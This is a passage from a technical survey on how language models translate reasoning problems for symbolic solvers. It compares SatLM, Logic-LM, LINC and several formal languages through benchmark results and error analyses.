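With more recent models, the baseline scores have changed more than the pattern. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On GSM8K, it scored 94.6% with chain of thought and 87.7% when it wrote Python code without a worked example. On the logic grid puzzles of ZebraLogic, it scored 28.2% with chain of thought and 38.1% with Python code, again without an example. He and Wang noticed that GPT-4o tended to write procedures when simply asked for code. They then added one worked example that copied each sentence of a puzzle as a comment and followed it with a constraint, and accuracy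 on ZebraLogic rose to 71.7%. Some of that gain may come from having an example at all and not from its declarative style. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-4o scored 62.1% when it wrote constraints and 8.9% with chain of thought. These puzzles have thousands of possible arrangements to rule out and no indication of what order to do it in.

### Law school puzzles

On AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the law school admission test, SatLM got 35.0% right with one sample and 37.4% with a vote over five samples. The previous record was 30.9%, set by a model trained on the full training set. These scores are now of historical interest. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that five of six frontier models answered more than 97% of over 1,000 LSAT questions correctly, although that figure is for the whole test and not for the AR-LSAT puzzles.

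The program method has no score on these puzzles because Ye and colleagues saw no way to write them as PAL-style programs. Solving them can take a proof by contradiction, and Python has no rules of inference. This seems too pessimistic about Python. In their own example, a doctor prescribes exactly five of nine treatments under six conditions, and a short loop could test all 126 possible choices. PAL's prompts taught the model to write out a known solution step by step, and the puzzles were a poor fit for that style of program more than for Python itself.

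The specification that the researchers wrote by hand for the same example contains a translation mistake. Option A is the pair of treatments F and M, but its line in the specification tests U and V, the pair in option D. The mistake doesn't affect the result because the correct option is E, and Z3 would run the specification without reporting an error.

### Taking the solver away

In SatLM, unlike in chain of thought, the model writes constraints and a solver works on them. To separate the effects of these two changes, Ye and colleagues kept the constraints but removed the solver. In one variant, the model solved its own constraints by chain of thought. In another, it had to answer immediately after writing them.

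| Method | GSM-Sys | GSM8K | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought from the question | 46.5 | 62.7 | 40.8 |
| Constraints, then an immediate answer | 26.6 | 23.7 | 40.7 |
| Constraints, then chain of thought | 54.5 | 63.2 | 48.9 |
| Constraints, then Z3 | 69.4 | 71.8 | 68.3 |

Writing constraints improves accuracy only slightly if the model must then solve them itself. When the model wrote constraints and then answered immediately, it scored 26.6% on GSM-Sys, against 21.0% when it answered without writing anything first. He-Yueya and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K fell from 69.4% to 22.4% when the model, rather than a solver, had to find the value of the unknown.

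On GSM-Sys, constraints followed by chain of thought scored 8 points higher than chain of thought alone, and the solver added another 15. So about a third of SatLM's gain over chain of thought came from having the model write down the facts before solving the problem. On GSM8K, that step added only half a point, and nearly all the gain came from the solver.

Ye and colleagues then read 40 cases from each benchmark that Z3 had solved correctly but the model, working from the same constraints, had not. Since the constraints led Z3 to the right answer, the model's mistake was in solving them. A case counted as a planning error if the chain of reasoning was wrong, and as an execution error if the chain was right but a computation was wrong.

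| Type of error (%) | GSM-Sys | GSM8K | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 72.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| Execution | 27.5 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

A typical planning error comes from a question about three people whose ages add up to 100. Paul is 10 years older than Jean, and Peter is as old as the other two together. If Jean is j years old, the total is 4j + 20, so Jean is 20 and Peter is 50. The model dropped one j when adding the ages, wrote 3j + 20, and got 63.33 for Peter's age. It made an execution error in a question about Carly's wallet and purse, where it set up the right calculation but worked out 22 × 4 − 3 as 87 instead of 85.

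Python would have prevented the second mistake but not the first, and this distinction explains most of the difference between the benchmarks. On GSM8K, more than half of the errors that Z3 removed were execution errors, which a Python interpreter also removes. On GSM-Sys, 72.5% (29 of 40) were planning errors, which PAL doesn't prevent because it leaves the planning to the model. With 40 cases per benchmark the percentages are rough, but the gap between GSM-Sys and GSM8K is large enough to take seriously.

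### Declining to answer

When Z3 reports an error, a contradiction or several solutions, SatLM can abstain from answering. Ye and colleagues counted how often this happened on GSM-Sys.

| Share of GSM-Sys problems (%) | Programs | SatLM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 43.3 | 69.4 |
| Wrong answer | 52.5 | 20.6 |
| Error or timeout | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Unsatisfiable | – | 2.4 |
| Ambiguous | – | 5.0 |

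SatLM answered 90.0% of the problems and got 77.1% of those right, while programs answered 95.8% and got 45.2% of those right. That is about 113 wrong answers for SatLM and about 287 for programs.

One GSM8K failure shows how a contradiction can arise. The problem is to find how many rectangles, each 42 inches wide with an area of 1,638 square inches, would reach a length of 390 inches. The model used the name `rectangle_length` both for the 390 inches and for the length of a single rectangle, which is 1638 / 42 = 39. As equations, these two lines can't both be true, so Z3 reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable. Python would overwrite 390 with 39, divide it by the width on the model's next line, and return 0.93 instead of the correct answer, 10.

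Abstention accounts for little of the gap on GSM-Sys between SatLM's 77.1% and the programs' 45.2%. Most of it comes from better solutions. If every unsatisfiable or ambiguous specification had produced a wrong answer instead, SatLM would have answered 97.4% of the problems and been right on 71.3% of those, still 26 points above the programs.

The signals help much more on CLUTRR. Z3 found 15.5% of the specifications unsatisfiable and 5.0% ambiguous, and SatLM was right on 89.9% of the stories it answered. Counting the flagged stories as wrong would lower its accuracy to 70.8%, below the programs' 73.7%. One flagged story says that Gloria has a brother, Jeff. The model wrote the pair as daughter and brother, apparently repeating "daughter" from the line before, and no family can satisfy that constraint.

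Even with abstention, SatLM gave a wrong answer with no warning on two thirds of the problems it failed to solve in GSM-Sys and about a quarter of the ones it failed on in CLUTRR. In one problem, Jonathan needs 2 more toys to have five times James's 80, so he has 398. The model misread this, adding 2 to 400 and then subtracting it again, and Z3 returned 400. These constraints have exactly one solution, so neither check catches the error.

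Z3's signals also don't show whether the model mistranslated the question or the question was badly posed. *Robustness Assessment of Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) uses the same two checks, for a contradiction and for a second solution, to reject badly posed questions. If the fish question never related Cy's catch to Ann's, even a faithful translation would be ambiguous.

Declining to answer is useful in either case, because language models are poor at it on their own. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 of them on unanswerable questions, and according to *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), further training in reasoning made them 24% worse on average at abstaining. An abstention loses a correct answer only if something else would have found it, and a system with a fallback can respond by trying another method.

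### Limits of the method

For problems whose text already gives a procedure, Ye and colleagues suggest combining the two styles of prompt. They also point out that SatLM inherits the solver's weaknesses, such as slowness on products of unknowns. One GSM8K question adds the sum and the product of two ages. It is linear because one age is given as 10, but if both ages were unknown it would contain a product of two variables. Some subjects are also hard to write in first-order logic.

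Later measurements suggest that the effect of translation on accuracy depends heavily on the type of question. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) had five models translate questions for an SMT solver and found that accuracy changed by anywhere from +34.8% on logical tasks to −44.5% on factual ones. A factual question depends on knowledge that its text doesn't supply, so there is little to translate. The paper also combined several measures of uncertainty to decide which translations to trust, and cut errors by 14% to 100% while abstaining on few questions.

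SatLM also writes only one specification, runs Z3 once and reports the result, even when Z3 finds that the specification contradicts itself. Ye and colleagues proposed returning such failures to the model for a second try. Later systems also use these failures in other ways. For example, Ni and colleagues sample several formalizations and discard the contradictory and ambiguous ones before voting.

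## Logical deduction with theorem provers: Logic-LM and LINC

SatLM translates a problem once and abstains if the solver reports an error. Logic-LM (Pan et al., 2023) instead sends the solver's error message back to the language model and can fall back on chain of thought. LINC (Olausson, Gu et al., 2023) has the model translate each problem ten times and takes a majority vote. Both systems work mainly on deduction, where the task is to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given a set of premises.

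### Two calls to the prover

Suppose that every researcher who attended a talk got a badge, that Mia is a researcher, and that Mia has no badge. Did she attend? In first-order logic, the premises are:

```
∀x (Researcher(x) ∧ Attended(x) → Badge(x))
Researcher(mia)
¬Badge(mia)
```

The symbol ∀x means "for all x", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The conclusion to test is ¬Attended(mia), which means that Mia did not attend.

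The first call to the prover adds Attended(mia), the negation of the conclusion, and looks for a contradiction. Prover9 rewrites every formula as a clause, a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. The rule about badges becomes ¬Researcher(x) ∨ ¬Attended(x) ∨ Badge(x), where ∨ means "or". The prover then applies resolution: if one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, it merges the two clauses, leaving out the statement and its negation.

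1. The rule, with Mia for x, and Researcher(mia) give ¬Attended(mia) ∨ Badge(mia).
2. That clause and Attended(mia) give Badge(mia).
3. Badge(mia) and ¬Badge(mia) leave an empty clause, which is a contradiction.

Mia therefore can't have attended. The second call adds the conclusion itself, ¬Attended(mia), and finds no contradiction, because all four formulas are true in a world that contains only Mia, a researcher who didn't attend and has no badge. The label is therefore "true".

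If the conclusion were "Mia attended", the two calls would swap results and the label would be "false". If it were "Mia speaks French", neither call would find a contradiction, because none of the premises are about languages.

| Premises and the negated conclusion | Premises and the conclusion | Label |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | no contradiction | true |
| no contradiction | contradiction | false |
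| no contradiction | no contradiction | uncertain |
| contradiction | contradiction | none, since the premises contradict each other |

With only the first call, a system could not tell "false" from "uncertain". Some systems skip the second call if the first succeeds, which saves time but misses contradictory premises. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) uses a procedure of this kind. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids missing contradictions by first checking that the premises can all be true together.

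When Prover9 finds no contradiction, it may have run out of new clauses to derive, which supports the label "uncertain", but it may also have run out of time. Some searches would never end, because no method settles every question in first-order logic. LINC writes its formulas in the syntax of NLTK, a Python library for language processing. NLTK's *Interface to the Prover9 Theorem Prover*, by Garrette and Klein, gives different exit codes to a search that ran out of clauses and one that hit its time limit, which is 60 seconds by default. A pipeline that treats the two alike will report "uncertain" for problems it didn't finish.

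A companion program, Mace4, can supply positive evidence that a conclusion doesn't follow. According to *Automated Verification Of Role-Based Access Control Policies Constraints Using Prover9* (2015), it searches for finite counterexamples. For "Mia speaks French", it must find one small world where she does and another where she doesn't.

### How Logic-LM works

Logic-LM uses a different formal language and solver for each of four kinds of problem. Pan and colleagues assigned each benchmark to a solver in advance, so the language model does not select one.

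| Kind of problem | What the model writes | Solver | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step deduction | facts, if-then rules and a query | Pyke | PrOntoQA, ProofWriter |
| First-order logic | premises and a conclusion | Prover9 | FOLIO |
| Putting objects in order | variables, their possible values and constraints | python-constraint | LogicalDeduction |
| Law school puzzles | constraints in SatLM's format | Z3 | AR-LSAT |

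LogicalDeduction is a set of 300 problems about the order of three, five or seven objects, such as books on a shelf. "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes `blue_book > yellow_book`, and in a five-book problem each book has a position from 1 to 5.

Pyke is weaker than Prover9 because it only chains rules, forward from the known facts or backward from the query. It can apply the badge rule only to someone known to have attended, and no fact or rule establishes that Mia did, so it would leave the question open. Prover9 answers it by assuming Mia attended and deriving a contradiction. PrOntoQA problems don't need this kind of argument.

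The prompt for the first stage, formulation, explains the grammar of the formal language and shows worked problems that pair each sentence with its formula. The solver then runs on the model's output. If it returns an error, a repair prompt gives the model the faulty text, the error message and examples of common mistakes with corrections. This repeats until there are no more errors or the system reaches a set number of revisions.

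The system then interprets the solver's output, and the method depends on the solver. Prover9's result maps directly to true, false or unknown. Pyke returns a value that the system compares with the statement being tested. If the statement is that a nail does not conduct electricity and Pyke derives that it does, the answer is "false". For ordering problems, the solver lists every arrangement that fits the constraints, and a rule checks the answer options against the list. For the law school puzzles, the system tries to prove each option separately.

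If the solver never accepts the formalization, Logic-LM answers by chain of thought.

### What Logic-LM and its repair step achieved

Pan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models of the time. The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-4 solved, with fallback but without repair.

| Benchmark | Answer only | Chain of thought | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 77.4 | 98.8 | 83.2 |
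| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| FOLIO | 69.1 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| LogicalDeduction | 71.3 | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT | 33.3 | 35.1 | 43.0 |

Pan and colleagues report average gains of 39.2% over answering directly and 18.4% over chain of thought. These are relative gains, averaged over the three models and five benchmarks. In percentage points, the averages are 16.9 and 7.3.

Logic-LM's lead over chain of thought grew with the length of the deduction. On ProofWriter, it rose from 7.1% for problems that need no deduction to 39.4% for the deepest ones. Pan and colleagues expected this because translating a problem into formal language should be about equally hard however many steps its solution takes.

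PrOntoQA is the exception. All of GPT-4's formalizations ran there, but about one in six led to a wrong answer, even though chain of thought solved almost all of the problems. Repair and fallback didn't help because both start only when the solver reports an error.

Repair did raise the execution rate on the two benchmarks with the most errors. GPT-3.5 in this table is text-davinci-003.

| Model and benchmark | Execution rate, before → after repair (%) | Accuracy when executed, before → after repair (%) |
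|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, FOLIO | 66.7 → 84.3 | 61.8 → 64.3 |
| GPT-3.5, AR-LSAT | 11.3 → 21.8 | 57.7 → 60.3 |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 79.9 → 85.8 | 80.4 → 79.9 |
| GPT-4, AR-LSAT | 32.6 → 39.8 | 60.0 → 58.8 |

Accuracy on the problems whose translations executed barely changed. Over three rounds of repair on FOLIO, the execution rate kept rising while overall accuracy levelled off. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the error messages, which help only with syntactic failures.

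### What the fallback hides

Logic-LM answers 43.0% of AR-LSAT's hard puzzles correctly, but its solver alone answers only 19.6% correctly. Ni and colleagues used the lower figure in their 2026 comparison of systems without fallbacks. The published execution rates and accuracies are precise enough to calculate the underlying problem counts for both AR-LSAT and FOLIO.

| GPT-4, before repair | FOLIO | AR-LSAT |
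|---|---|---|
| Problems | 204 | 230 |
| Answered by the solver | 163 | 75 |
| … and right | 131 | 45 |
| Answered by the fallback | 41 | 155 |
| … and right | 30 | 54 |
| Accuracy with fallback | 78.9% | 43.0% |
| Accuracy without fallback | 64.2% | 19.6% |
| Chain of thought on all problems | 70.6% | 35.1% |

Without its fallback, Logic-LM does worse than chain of thought on the two benchmarks that people wrote in natural English. On these two, GPT-4 also had the most trouble producing formulas that would run. On AR-LSAT, the solver never answered two thirds of the puzzles, which the headline accuracy does not show.

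The solver still helped. Chain of thought solved about 81 of the law school puzzles in its own run. If the fallback gave the same answers as that run, 54 of the 81 came from puzzles that used the fallback, so chain of thought got only about 27 of the other 75 right, while the solver got 45. The same calculation for FOLIO gives 114 for chain of thought and 131 for the solver. Using the solver where it works and chain of thought elsewhere was a sensible way to build a system, but the combined score is a poor measure of how well the model translates.

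Repair also helps less when the system has a fallback. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, repair let the solver answer about 12 more problems, about 9 of them correctly. That 75% accuracy is close to the fallback's 73%, so repair would have added almost nothing to a system with a fallback. On AR-LSAT, about 9 of 17 repaired puzzles were answered correctly. The fallback, at 35% accuracy, would have solved about 6, so repair gained perhaps three puzzles out of 230.

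Later systems depend less on the fallback. Using GPT-4, Draft-and-Prune (Ni and colleagues) scored 78.4% on AR-LSAT without a fallback and 80.7% with one. Using GPT-4o, CLOVER, which builds each formula from smaller parts of the sentence, scored 46.8% without a fallback and 62.8% with one.

### How LINC works

LINC's prompt contains eight problems from FOLIO's training set, with a formula after each sentence. The model translates a new problem in the same way, and Prover9 returns true, false, uncertain or an error. LINC does this for ten translations of each problem, sampled with some randomness so that they differ. It discards translations that produce errors, with no attempt at repair and no fallback method. It then reports the most common label among the rest, or the label that came first if there is a tie.

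Olausson and colleagues compared this with three methods that use no prover. In these, the model answered directly, reasoned by chain of thought, or wrote the formulas and then judged the conclusion itself. Each of these methods also took a majority vote over ten samples. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters.

The tests used 182 problems from FOLIO and 360 from ProofWriter. Both used the eight FOLIO examples, so ProofWriter tested generalization to problems with more premises, an average of 18.8 compared with 5.3 in FOLIO.

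| Model | FOLIO, LINC | FOLIO, without a prover | ProofWriter, LINC | ProofWriter, without a prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder+ | 56.0 | 41.8 | about 82 | about 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 54.9 | 96.4 | about 44 |
| GPT-4 | 72.5 | 75.3 | 98.3 | about 72 |

The comparison scores are for chain of thought, except in two cells. GPT-3.5's score on FOLIO is the best from any of the three methods. With all three methods, StarCoder+ scored close to random guessing among three labels on ProofWriter.

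On ProofWriter, a small open model using a prover beat GPT-4 using chain of thought by 10 points. GPT-3.5's accuracy without a prover fell to chance once a proof needed more than one step, but with LINC it stayed nearly perfect up to five steps, the longest in the set. ProofWriter's short, templated sentences are easy to translate, and irrelevant premises don't cause Prover9 to make errors. Having the model write the formulas without running the prover did not help, much as Ye and colleagues had found with SatLM's constraints.

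FOLIO's sentences are more natural, and on that dataset the prover's advantage shrank as the models got better. With GPT-4, chain of thought scored 2.8 points higher, a difference of five problems that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

Voting helped LINC but not chain of thought on FOLIO. The weaker models gained most, probably because they wrote more formulas with syntax errors and ten attempts gave them more chances at one that ran. But when Ni and colleagues tried a LINC-style vote on AR-LSAT with GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 38.2% with one translation to 44.7% with ten, then stayed there with twenty.

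### Three failure types for each method

GPT-4 scored about the same on FOLIO with LINC as with chain of thought, so Olausson and colleagues checked whether it failed on the same problems with both methods. They first sorted LINC's failures into three types.

- **Unstated information.** One set of premises says that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4's formulas never state that Harry is a person, so the rule doesn't apply to him and Prover9 returns "uncertain".
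- **Information lost in the choice of symbols.** Barutin Cove lies off Antarctica and has the name of a Bulgarian town. Does Antarctica have a cove with a Bulgarian name? GPT-4 wrote `BarutinCove` as the name of an object, but to Prover9 a name is an arbitrary label. Without a formula saying that the object is a cove, the answer is "uncertain".
- **Syntax errors.** These affected 38% of StarCoder+'s translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's. Most often the model used one symbol in two ways, for instance `Summer` both as a property of years and as a thing that students love.

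Chain of thought failed in other ways.

- **An answer that doesn't match the reasoning.** Asked whether platypuses are reptiles, GPT-4 noted that the premises gave no evidence for it and then answered "false" instead of "uncertain".
- **Invalid deductions.** The premises say that students with an F1 visa must apply for a work permit, and that Mike must apply for one. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa. The same mistake in the badge example would be to conclude that anyone with a badge attended the talk.
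- **Proofs it couldn't find.** In one problem, the way to show that a Greyhound is not a Boeing 707 is to assume that it is one and derive a contradiction. None of GPT-4's ten attempts began like that. Prover9 begins every proof that way.

Two of LINC's failure types lose information in translation. Losing a premise can remove a proof but never create one, so these failures can turn "true" and "false" answers into "uncertain". LINC answered "uncertain" for 57% of the problems, compared with 41% for chain of thought. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it correctly identified only 60% of the true and false conclusions, while chain of thought identified 75%.

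The two methods also often got different problems wrong. Of the 182 problems, LINC alone failed on 29, chain of thought alone failed on 24, and both failed on 21. Olausson and colleagues judged 16 of those 21 to be ambiguous or faulty. Choosing the right method for each problem would have given a score of 88.5%.

The LINC paper also measured how often two methods gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the problems that at least one of them got wrong. The share was 52% to 56% for pairs of the three methods without a prover, and 14% to 22% for LINC paired with each of them. This is good evidence that a prover changes which mistakes GPT-4 makes on FOLIO, although Olausson and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for other formal languages and tasks.

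Because FOLIO contains errors, small differences in results on it mean less. Olausson and colleagues removed 22 faulty problems before they started. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, later audited the same part of the benchmark by hand and found that 8.4% of its labels were wrong. When they ran a solver on FOLIO's original formulas, the result disagreed with the published label 18% of the time.

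### Both systems with 2026 models

Canoğlu and Qara reran Logic-LM and LINC with five recent models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. The results for ProverQA, a newer benchmark, are for its hard problems, which take six to nine steps.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | LINC | Canoğlu and Qara's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.9 | 83.1 | 78.0 | 88.4 |
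| ProofWriter | 87.0 | 81.6 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| ProverQA | 65.0 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 78.8 |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

LINC still does best where the sentences are simple, and it still trails chain of thought slightly on FOLIO.

Canoğlu and Qara's own method uses the difference between the two kinds of failure. It reverses the order of Logic-LM's fallback, so the language model answers first and the prover takes over only if that answer is "uncertain". The model writes its reasoning as a series of small deductions, and Prover9 checks each one separately, so one bad formula affects a single step instead of the whole problem. If the model's answer is "uncertain", the system tries to prove the conclusion, and then its negation, from the premises plus the deductions that passed.

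The models answered "uncertain" too often. On ProverQA, they gave this answer to 47.4% of the questions, although the set is balanced across the three labels. Across the four benchmarks, the prover corrected 326 of these answers and made 19 correct ones wrong.

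## Choosing the formal language and the solver

SatLM writes every problem for Z3, while Logic-LM assigns each benchmark to one of four solvers. Neither design was based on a comparison of the alternatives under equal conditions. The choice of language affects accuracy because some languages can't express some problems, and models write some languages much better than others.

### What the main languages can state

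| Language | What the model writes | Typical solver |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | premises and a conclusion, with predicates and quantifiers | Prover9 |
| SMT formulas | logical conditions that can include numbers, functions and arrays | Z3 |
| Pyke rules | facts and if-then rules | Pyke |
| Answer set program | facts, rules with exceptions, and forbidden combinations | Clingo |
| Constraint model | variables with a limited range of values, constraints, and often a quantity to minimize | CP-SAT |
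| Mixed-integer program | linear equations and inequalities, with some variables limited to whole numbers | Gurobi |
| PDDL | actions, a starting state and a goal | a planner, such as Fast Downward |

First-order logic suits general statements about people and things. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) credits it with a good balance between what it can express and how hard it is to compute with. First-order logic has no built-in arithmetic. SMT formulas add it, but the language model must declare a type for every variable and function.

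Pyke's rules have no operator for "either A or B, but not both" and limited support for "there exists", so Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024) could not run Pyke on FOLIO in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*.

Constraint models suit puzzles, timetables and schedules. Their languages offer ready-made constraints, such as `all_different`, for common patterns. A language model can write a constraint model in MiniZinc, which works with many solvers, or build one in Python with OR-Tools, a Google library that includes the CP-SAT solver. Mixed-integer programs are stricter because every condition must be linear.

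PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is for problems whose answer is a sequence of actions. The model lists what each action requires and what it changes. Picking up a cup, for example, requires an empty hand and leaves the cup in it. A planner then searches for a sequence that leads from the starting state to the goal.

### One seating rule in three languages

Suppose Ann, Bob, Cy and Dee sit in a row of four seats, and Ann does not sit next to Bob. In Z3's Python syntax, with `ann` and `bob` as seat numbers, the rule is:

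```
And(ann - bob != 1, bob - ann != 1)
```

In MiniZinc it is:

```
constraint abs(ann - bob) != 1;
```

In an answer set program for Clingo it is:

```
:- seat(ann, X), seat(bob, Y), |X - Y| = 1.
```

A Clingo line that starts with `:-` forbids whatever follows, so this one describes the arrangements to exclude, while the other two describe those to keep. A model that carried `!= 1` over from MiniZinc would force Ann and Bob to sit together. Clingo would accept the line and find the same number of arrangements, since 12 of the 24 possible orders put the two side by side and 12 keep them apart.

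In first-order logic, a seat number is only a name, so the translation must also list which seats are adjacent and which are not. A mixed-integer program can't use an absolute value. It needs an extra variable z that is 0 or 1, and two inequalities:

ann − bob ≥ 2 − 5z
bob − ann ≥ 2 − 5(1 − z)

If z is 0, Ann sits at least two seats above Bob, and the second line holds for any seats. If z is 1, Bob sits at least two seats above Ann, and the first line holds for any seats. The encoding is correct, but it doesn't look much like the sentence it translates, which leaves more room for mistakes.

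### Rules with exceptions

The languages also differ in what they conclude from missing information. "Birds fly, unless they are penguins" is a single line in an answer set program:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

Here `not` means "there is no evidence that". If the program also contains `bird(tweety)`, Clingo concludes that Tweety flies, and it withdraws the conclusion if someone adds `penguin(tweety)`. In first-order logic and SMT, a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. A prover given the same rule and the fact that Tweety is a bird returns "uncertain", because the facts don't rule out that Tweety is a penguin.

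Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, measured how much this matters. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, translated the same problems into answer set programs for Clingo and into SMT formulas. In both versions, the model could revise its work after seeing the solver's output. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Problems | SMT | Answer set programs |
|---|---|---|
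| Hard logic grid puzzles | 72.2 | 56.2 |
| Sudoku variants | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| Default rules: does the conclusion hold in every possible case? | 35.8 | 92.9 |
| Default rules: does it hold in at least one? | 35.0 | 84.3 |

Guessing would score about 33% on the default-rule questions. The SMT version answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the questions about every possible case, as we would expect from the Tweety example. On the grid puzzles, which have no default rules, the SMT version did better than the others.

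### Three solvers and four models

Lam and colleagues compared Z3, Prover9 and Pyke on PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO, with 200 problems per test set. They gave each model one worked example, using the same problem for every solver and changing only its translation. They allowed no fallback and almost no repair. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, and the ProofWriter results are for its three-answer version.

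| Model | ProofWriter, Z3 | ProofWriter, Prover9 | ProofWriter, Pyke | FOLIO, Z3 | FOLIO, Prover9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 95.7 | 79.2 | 36.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.9 | 87.0 | 53.3 | 24.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 91.0 | 62.5 | 36.7 | 25.5 | 50.0 |
| Command R+ | 87.0 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 32.5 |

Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on ProofWriter varied by 54 points depending on the solver. The two OpenAI models did best on ProofWriter with Prover9, and the other two models did best with Z3. On FOLIO, all four did best with Prover9.

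Z3 did worse than Prover9 on FOLIO mostly because fewer of its formulas ran. Only 40% of GPT-4o's Z3 translations ran, but 90% of those gave the right answer. With Prover9, 84% ran and 79% of those were right. Over all the datasets, Z3's accuracy when executed was 97% to 99%, and Prover9's was 75% to 98%. According to the paper's text, Prover9 had the smaller gap between running and being right, but the results table shows the opposite. Part of Z3's higher accuracy when executed may come from the scoring, because the Z3 pipeline tested each conclusion and its negation and counted contradictory translations as failures to run.

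Changes to a model can also alter the result. When Lam and colleagues reran SatLM's ProofWriter experiment, the execution rate fell from 99% to 20% because GPT-3.5 had begun to omit a closing bracket from `ForAll()`. They corrected this error in their own tests, the only repair they allowed. All four models are now old and their scores are out of date, but the tests show how much the solvers could affect an early comparison between two systems.

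### Four notations and seven models

Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, separated the effect of notation from the effect of logic more cleanly. They had seven models translate PrOntoQA and ProofWriter problems into four languages: Pyke rules, answer set programs, first-order logic in its usual notation, and first-order logic in NLTK's notation. Prover9 solved the problems in both first-order notations, after a small program converted the usual notation into NLTK's. They tested each combination with eight prompt styles, without repair or fallback. The table shows overall accuracy in percent, averaged over the prompt styles and the two datasets.

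| Model | First-order logic | NLTK notation | Answer set programs | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven | 65.3 | 60.4 | 53.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama-8B | 52.0 | 54.9 | 6.8 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 77.3 |

The first two columns differ only in notation. The gap between them averages 4.9 points, with standard errors of 2.5 and 2.9, so it could be chance, and it reverses for two of the three models shown. The gaps between first-order logic and the two logic programming languages are larger, but they also depend on the model. Llama-8B could hardly write an answer set program, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best with answer set programs.

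The typical errors differed by language. In Pyke, models left out line breaks. In answer set programs, they confused the two negations (`-` for "is false" and `not` for "there is no evidence that") and wrote invalid combinations such as `-not p1(wren)`. In both versions of first-order logic, they misplaced brackets or used one predicate with different numbers of arguments. Beiser and colleagues suspect that the differences reflect how much of each language the models saw in training, but they did not test this.

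### One solver behind two languages

The largest controlled comparison uses harder problems and more recent models. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced CP-SynC-XL, a benchmark of 100 combinatorial problems such as scheduling bus drivers, packing squares and routing vehicles. Of these, 58 require any valid solution and 42 require the best one. Each problem comes in many sizes, giving 4,577 instances in total.

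GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote three solutions to every problem:

- a Python program that used only the standard library, so the model had to design the search itself;
- a Python program that stated the constraints through OR-Tools and left the search to CP-SAT;
- a MiniZinc model, which also ran on CP-SAT.

A solution had to work for every instance of its problem. Before scoring, an automatic check ran it on a small instance and then on a harder one with a time limit. If the solution failed, the model received the error and could revise it up to four times. These checks tested whether the solution ran and returned output in the right format, not whether the answer was correct. In the final runs, each solution had 256 seconds per instance, and a separate verifier judged the answers. Wang and colleagues dropped every instance that their own reference solver couldn't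 settle in that time, so the results cover the remaining 2,565.

| Model | Measure (%) | Python | Python with OR-Tools | MiniZinc with OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | accuracy | 63.4 | 70.2 | 52.2 |
| | accuracy when executed | 81.2 | 89.3 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | accuracy | 60.6 | 71.6 | 54.4 |
| | accuracy when executed | 85.6 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | accuracy | 29.1 | 43.9 | 30.0 |
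| | accuracy when executed | 60.9 | 83.9 | 88.8 |

Python with OR-Tools solved the most instances with every model. MiniZinc was usually last or nearly so, yet its answers were the most reliable.

The two rankings differ because MiniZinc so often gave no answer. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it gave none for 43.5% of the instances, compared with 21.9% for plain Python and 21.4% for OR-Tools. It gave a wrong answer for 4.3%, compared with 14.7% for Python and 8.3% for OR-Tools.

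The methods also differ in what a returned answer guarantees. Plain Python returns whatever the model's own procedure produces. GPT-5.3-Codex's program for packing squares returned a correctly formatted but useless answer, with every square in the same corner, when its search budget ran out. CP-SAT returns only assignments that satisfy the constraints it received, so its wrong answers come from wrong constraints, which an audit traced to misread problem descriptions. MiniZinc also checks types and structure before the solver starts, which stops some faulty constraint models.

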